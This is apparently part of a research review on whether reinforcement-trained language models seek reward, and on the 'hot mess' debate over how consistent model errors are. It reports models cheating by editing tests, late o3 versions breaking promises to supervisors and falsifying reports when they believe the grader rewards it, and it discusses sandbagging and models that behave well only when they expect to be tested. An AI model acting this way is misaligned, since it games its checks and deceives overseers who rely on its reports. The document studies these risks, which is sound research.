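The reward itself is an obvious candidate for the utility function of a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a model always did whatever it expected would earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Someone who knew what the model believed about its grader could then predict what it would do in any graded task, however unfamiliar.

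In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner warned against assuming that trained agents seek reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. This can produce a system that reliably earns reward without having any concept of reward, let alone wanting it. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes an example from the literature that followed Turner, in which a robot has a habit of grabbing any trash in the middle of its view. The habit earns reward, but reward plays no part in the decision to grab. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to move right, also supports Turner's point.

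Turner's argument shows that pursuing reward is not the automatic result of training on reward, but a particular system might still learn to do it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two behaviors that people often confuse:

- Reward hacking means earning high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. A well-known example is a game-playing boat that spins in circles to collect points. It has no concept of a reward, so it is not seeking one.
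- Reward-seeking means working out what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. A model that could cheat on a programming test might decide against it because a grader would probably notice. It behaves as intended, but for a different reason than its developers wanted.

High scores therefore don't show that a model is seeking reward, and good behavior doesn't show that it isn't.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

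Several researchers have borrowed ideas from evolutionary biology to work out which tendencies reinforcement learning strengthens. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which describes how traits spread in a population, also describes how traits spread among a language model's answers during training. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

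Suppose 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.52, and the covariance between this trait and reward is 0.016. If training reweights answers in proportion to their reward, the share of answers with the trait rises by 0.016/0.52, or 3.1 percentage points, to 23.1%. After ten such steps, it is 61%. The share rises even though reasoning about the grader is not itself rewarded, and the same would happen to a trait that had no effect on success but tended to occur in successful answers. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits they measured in language models during training.

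Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can solve each kind of task either with a habit that works only for that task or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Reward-seeking starts out a thousand times weaker than each habit. Training consists of 100 updates, and each update makes whatever would have earned the reward 10% stronger. With one kind of task, the habit and reward-seeking both gain from all 100 updates, so reward-seeking remains a thousand times weaker. With ten kinds of task, each habit gains from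 only ten updates and becomes 2.6 times as strong as it was. Reward-seeking gains from all 100 and becomes about 13,800 times as strong as it was, which makes it about five times as strong as each habit.

The result depends on whether learning to seek reward in one task carries over to the others. If updates from other tasks have only half the effect, reward-seeking ends up with 7% of the strength of each habit. *Physics of RL* has a more careful toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however unlikely it was at the start. The required variety follows a power law, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start always multiplies the required variety by the same factor.

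Training on more varied tasks doesn't prevent every kind of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, more varied levels taught the agent to go for the coin, because going right no longer earned the full reward. But as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, more varied tasks can't separate an agent that serves the developers from one that seeks reward, because a reward-seeker that understands its grader earns the full reward in every task.

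### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If serving the developers and seeking reward lead to the same behavior in training, a test to tell them apart has to make them conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's graders rewarded one coding style and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. None of the documents described an AI system acting on these preferences.

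A model that follows the grader should write in one style in the first case and the other style in the second. In an earlier version of the test, the documents described only one party's preference. That version didn't work because models inferred that the other parties probably shared the preference, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please users.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of the four coding evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

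The next experiment tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behavior changed comparatively little from version to version. That difference makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from the documents.

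Another test examined whether models would keep a promise, a more serious decision than coding style. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
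|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The change of belief shifted the early version's choices by about 0.75 in log-odds, the scale that random utility models use, and the late version's by about 4.2. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

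Most earlier studies of language models held the models' beliefs fixed or ignored them. In this study, the researchers changed the beliefs and, as far as they could tell, did not change the utilities. A utility function that gave promises a fixed value would have mispredicted the late version's behavior in one of the two conditions. Modeling the late version as a reward-seeker with the right beliefs predicts the direction of the change in both.

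The method also measured larger shifts in models that had learned to reward hack. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points on one set of tasks. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those methods.

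### How far reward-seeking predicts behavior

The rise over training comes from a single run of one model, and it was clear on some coding tasks but weak or uncertain on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

This could mean that Olmo's training never produced much reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before they got reliable results, and they warn that a poor setup could explain a failure to find an effect in a new model. They also found that models could recite the invented facts when asked but still fail to use them in a task. The Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect seen in o3, but it is weak evidence about why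 Olmo didn't show that effect.

Evidence from inside another model supports the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. When Anthropic altered the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This kind of intervention, which the probes in *Utility Engineering* lacked, shows that the representation helped cause the behavior.

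Reward-seeking can also vary with context. A model might think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but rely on habits of politeness in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking on a stated set of tasks rather than treating it as a fixed property of a model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' score-chasing as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to pursuing good scores for their own sake.

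Even a perfectly consistent reward-seeker would be hard to predict when no grader is present, which is when prediction matters most. With no approval to pursue, its behavior depends on what it imagines a grader would want or on something else entirely. It then matters why the system seeks reward. Some systems might want approval for itself, and others might want it only to keep their developers from modifying them while they pursue another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may remove the extra reasoning behind such a plan, because that reasoning never changes what the system does while graders are watching. For the same reason, a researcher who fits a utility model to choices made while graders are watching can't tell which kind of system it describes. The two kinds behave differently when they believe that graders can no longer affect what happens to them.

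## Consistency of errors on long and difficult tasks

An agent that runs past the coin, or a model that always does what it expects a grader to reward, fails in much the same way each time, so someone who has worked out its goal can predict the failure. But a coding agent might break the login page on its first attempt at a task, delete a test on its second and succeed on its third. A utility function over outcomes can't predict which of these will come next.

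In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behavior becomes less coherent and a single goal describes it less well. This is nearly the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by giving AI models the same problems many times and checking whether they failed in the same way each time.

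### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose two models repeatedly take a ten-question test with five options per question, and both are right 60% of the time. The steady model always gets the same six questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other four. The erratic model answers every question correctly on 60% of its attempts and picks each of the four wrong options on 10%.

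To compare them, write each answer as five numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct answer, which is 0 if the answer is right and 2 if it is wrong. Averaged over many attempts, the error splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

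error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where both totals run over all the questions.

The erratic model's average answer is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the other four. Its bias² is therefore 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.2, and the rest of its error is variance.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |

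A researcher who saw the steady model take the test once could predict all its later mistakes. With the erratic model, the researcher could predict roughly how many mistakes it would make, but not which questions it would get wrong. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, and report similar results with this one.

### Thirty attempts at each problem

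Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each. For MMLU and GPQA, the attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance comes from the choice of examples as well as random sampling.

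On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a project's automated tests each attempt passed, so two attempts that failed the same tests counted as identical even if their code was different. For the safety questions that were open-ended and had no single correct answer, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied.

Errors were less consistent on problems where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, software problems and most sets of open-ended safety questions. The evidence from multiple-choice safety questions is weaker, because the paper shows only the question sets with noticeable trends.

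Models also reason for longer on harder problems. A commenter on the paper called the result trivial because harder problems cause more mistakes, but a model can make more mistakes without those mistakes being more scattered. For example, a hard question can have a tempting wrong answer that a model picks every time, which would lower error-incoherence.

To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each problem at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer when it is unsure, and a long argument can make more of the options look plausible. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

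Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the erratic model above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.6 to 0.15 and error-incoherence from 75% to 43%. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first before making a second.

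### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on the easiest questions. On the hardest, their errors tended to be less consistent, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

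In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks had from 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each network started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, always choosing its most probable next step. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and as network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

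That experiment is weak evidence about wrong goals, because every network was trained on examples of the right goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability rather than because they tended toward some other outcome. The variance is also unusual in that it comes from differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. A network that always chooses its most probable step will take the same steps every time it starts from the same point.

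RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings in the paper's summary of scale showed a robust trend toward less consistent errors as models grew. But those two settings were the small networks and a survey. The third, the only one that tested existing language models, had mixed results.

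The survey data are people's opinions. Four people drew up lists of AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 in all. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behavior. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. People may have judged a company less coherent than a simple organism because it has more goals, even if it pursues each one well.

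### A falling error rate and a rising share

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent overall. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions many times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always answers with the same wrong option | 40 | 10 |
| Other questions, and how often it gets them right | 60, at 80% | 90, at 90% |
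| Answers that are wrong | 52% | 19% |
| Answers that differ from its usual answer | 12% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that differ from its usual answer | 23% | 47% |

The large model makes fewer errors and changes its answer less often. But the share in the last row has doubled, because most of the consistent mistakes are gone.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log-based version of error-incoherence on multiple-choice questions is approximately this share. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The squared-distance version gives 0.89 and 0.11, so changing the formula doesn't remove the problem.

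They then reanalyzed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions. The same was true on GPQA. Larger models therefore gave more consistent answers even on hard questions, although in two of the families a larger share of their remaining errors was inconsistent.

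This objection does not undermine the result for reasoning length. Models made more errors on the problems they reasoned about for longest, and a larger share of those errors came from variance. Because both the total error and variance's share of it rose, the variance itself must have risen.

In his reply, Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the measure describes the makeup of errors, not how common they are. He and his co-authors revised their blog post to make this explicit. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", and the later version of the paper calls it "error-incoherence". In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors suggested a narrower name, "cross-sample error-consistency".

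The remaining disagreement is about what error-incoherence implies for safety. RobertM asks why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would have an error-incoherence of nearly 100%. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one attempt to the next. That is plausible for harm that occurs only if many attempts push in the same direction, but not for harm that a single attempt can do.

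### The task's target and the model's goal

Hägele and colleagues measure bias against the target of the task, such as giving the correct answer or passing every test. They acknowledge that bias has no meaning without a target. But a model could have a goal of its own, and steady pursuit of that goal can show up as noise in this measure.

Suppose a model has the fixed goal of looking incapable, so it answers every five-option question wrong, choosing at random among the four wrong options. Its average answer is 0 for the correct option and 0.25 for each of the others, which gives a bias² of 1.25 and a variance of 0.75. The error-incoherence is therefore 38%, or about 70% in the log-based version. If the researcher recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, the variance would be zero, because every answer is wrong.

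RobertM complained that the paper assumes models don't deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. The example shows that this holds only if the researcher records the outcome the model pursues. In the comments, RobertM also raised the possibility that a deceptive model might behave well whenever it expected a test, so that its only errors in tests would be unintentional. Measuring errors in tests can't rule this out.

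A system with the intended goal may still have good reason to vary its actions. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable player will lose to an attentive opponent. If each move were scored against a fixed target, the best strategy would look like noise.

Another commenter defended the measure. We would usually expect a highly skilled system with the wrong goal to fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did, so scattered errors are some evidence that a system is confused instead. This is a fair argument about observed errors, but the same commenter called the paper "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

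Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory that training a model to pursue a goal consistently should be hard. A language model is a dynamical system (one whose state changes step by step under fixed rules), and almost no possible dynamical systems are optimizers. RobertM replies that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says the point is that every such property takes work to achieve. The argument therefore doesn't show whether training will produce competent optimization before or after the right goal.

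"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The paper makes an exception for flawed training objectives. If the reward favors the wrong outcome, a model that learns it perfectly will have no variance, and all its error relative to what the developers wanted will be bias. The paper therefore recommends more attention to reward hacking.

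Variance can also have several causes, which call for different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes models that lose track of earlier information, models that never look for information they need, and models with the wrong values. It proposes repeating an important fact just before the decision and, separately, giving the model a way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would be better evidence of wrong values. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency on long tasks, but reports no test of this.

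### Consistent choices and inconsistent actions

In choice experiments, more capable models choose more consistently between described outcomes. These models can still make inconsistent errors on long tasks, partly because small slips add up. If an agent takes the intended step 99% of the time and its slips are independent, it will complete ten steps without a slip about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Whether a slip makes the task fail depends on whether the agent notices and recovers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests elementary skills separately because basic mistakes can cause larger tasks to fail.

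Mazeika and colleagues also scored their fit against the majority of repeated answers, but an agent usually makes each decision once. A utility function can therefore correctly predict which outcome a model favors and still poorly predict what happens on a particular run.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Graham and colleagues tested 16 chat models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, on 175 short, clear questions. They chose questions on which contradictory answers were unlikely to come from indifference or ambiguous wording. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another language model sorted its answers into incompatible positions. The models took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is good evidence of consistency on simple questions, but most of the models answered without extended reasoning and none had to carry out a long task.

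Models trained on narrow sets of bad behavior did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for AI systems with harmful goals, but a model like this may have no stable goal for a utility function to describe.

For longer tasks, the best recent evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

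(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on four out of five runs scores only 0.36 for consistency. Even the newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still had modest scores. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions on each run, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The scoring method could also explain this, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1, even if it fails in five different ways. Consistency rose with task difficulty for some agents and fell for others. The study therefore supports the claim that capable agents remain inconsistent over many steps, but it doesn't directly replicate the finding about error-incoherence.

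Some of the inconsistency comes from ambiguous instructions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that used a series of software tools. One measure of consistency averaged 0.72 on clearly structured tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones, and the differences between models on that measure were not statistically significant. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. Agents could be interpreting an unclear request differently at the start of each run, but a high chance of diverging at every step would produce the same figure.
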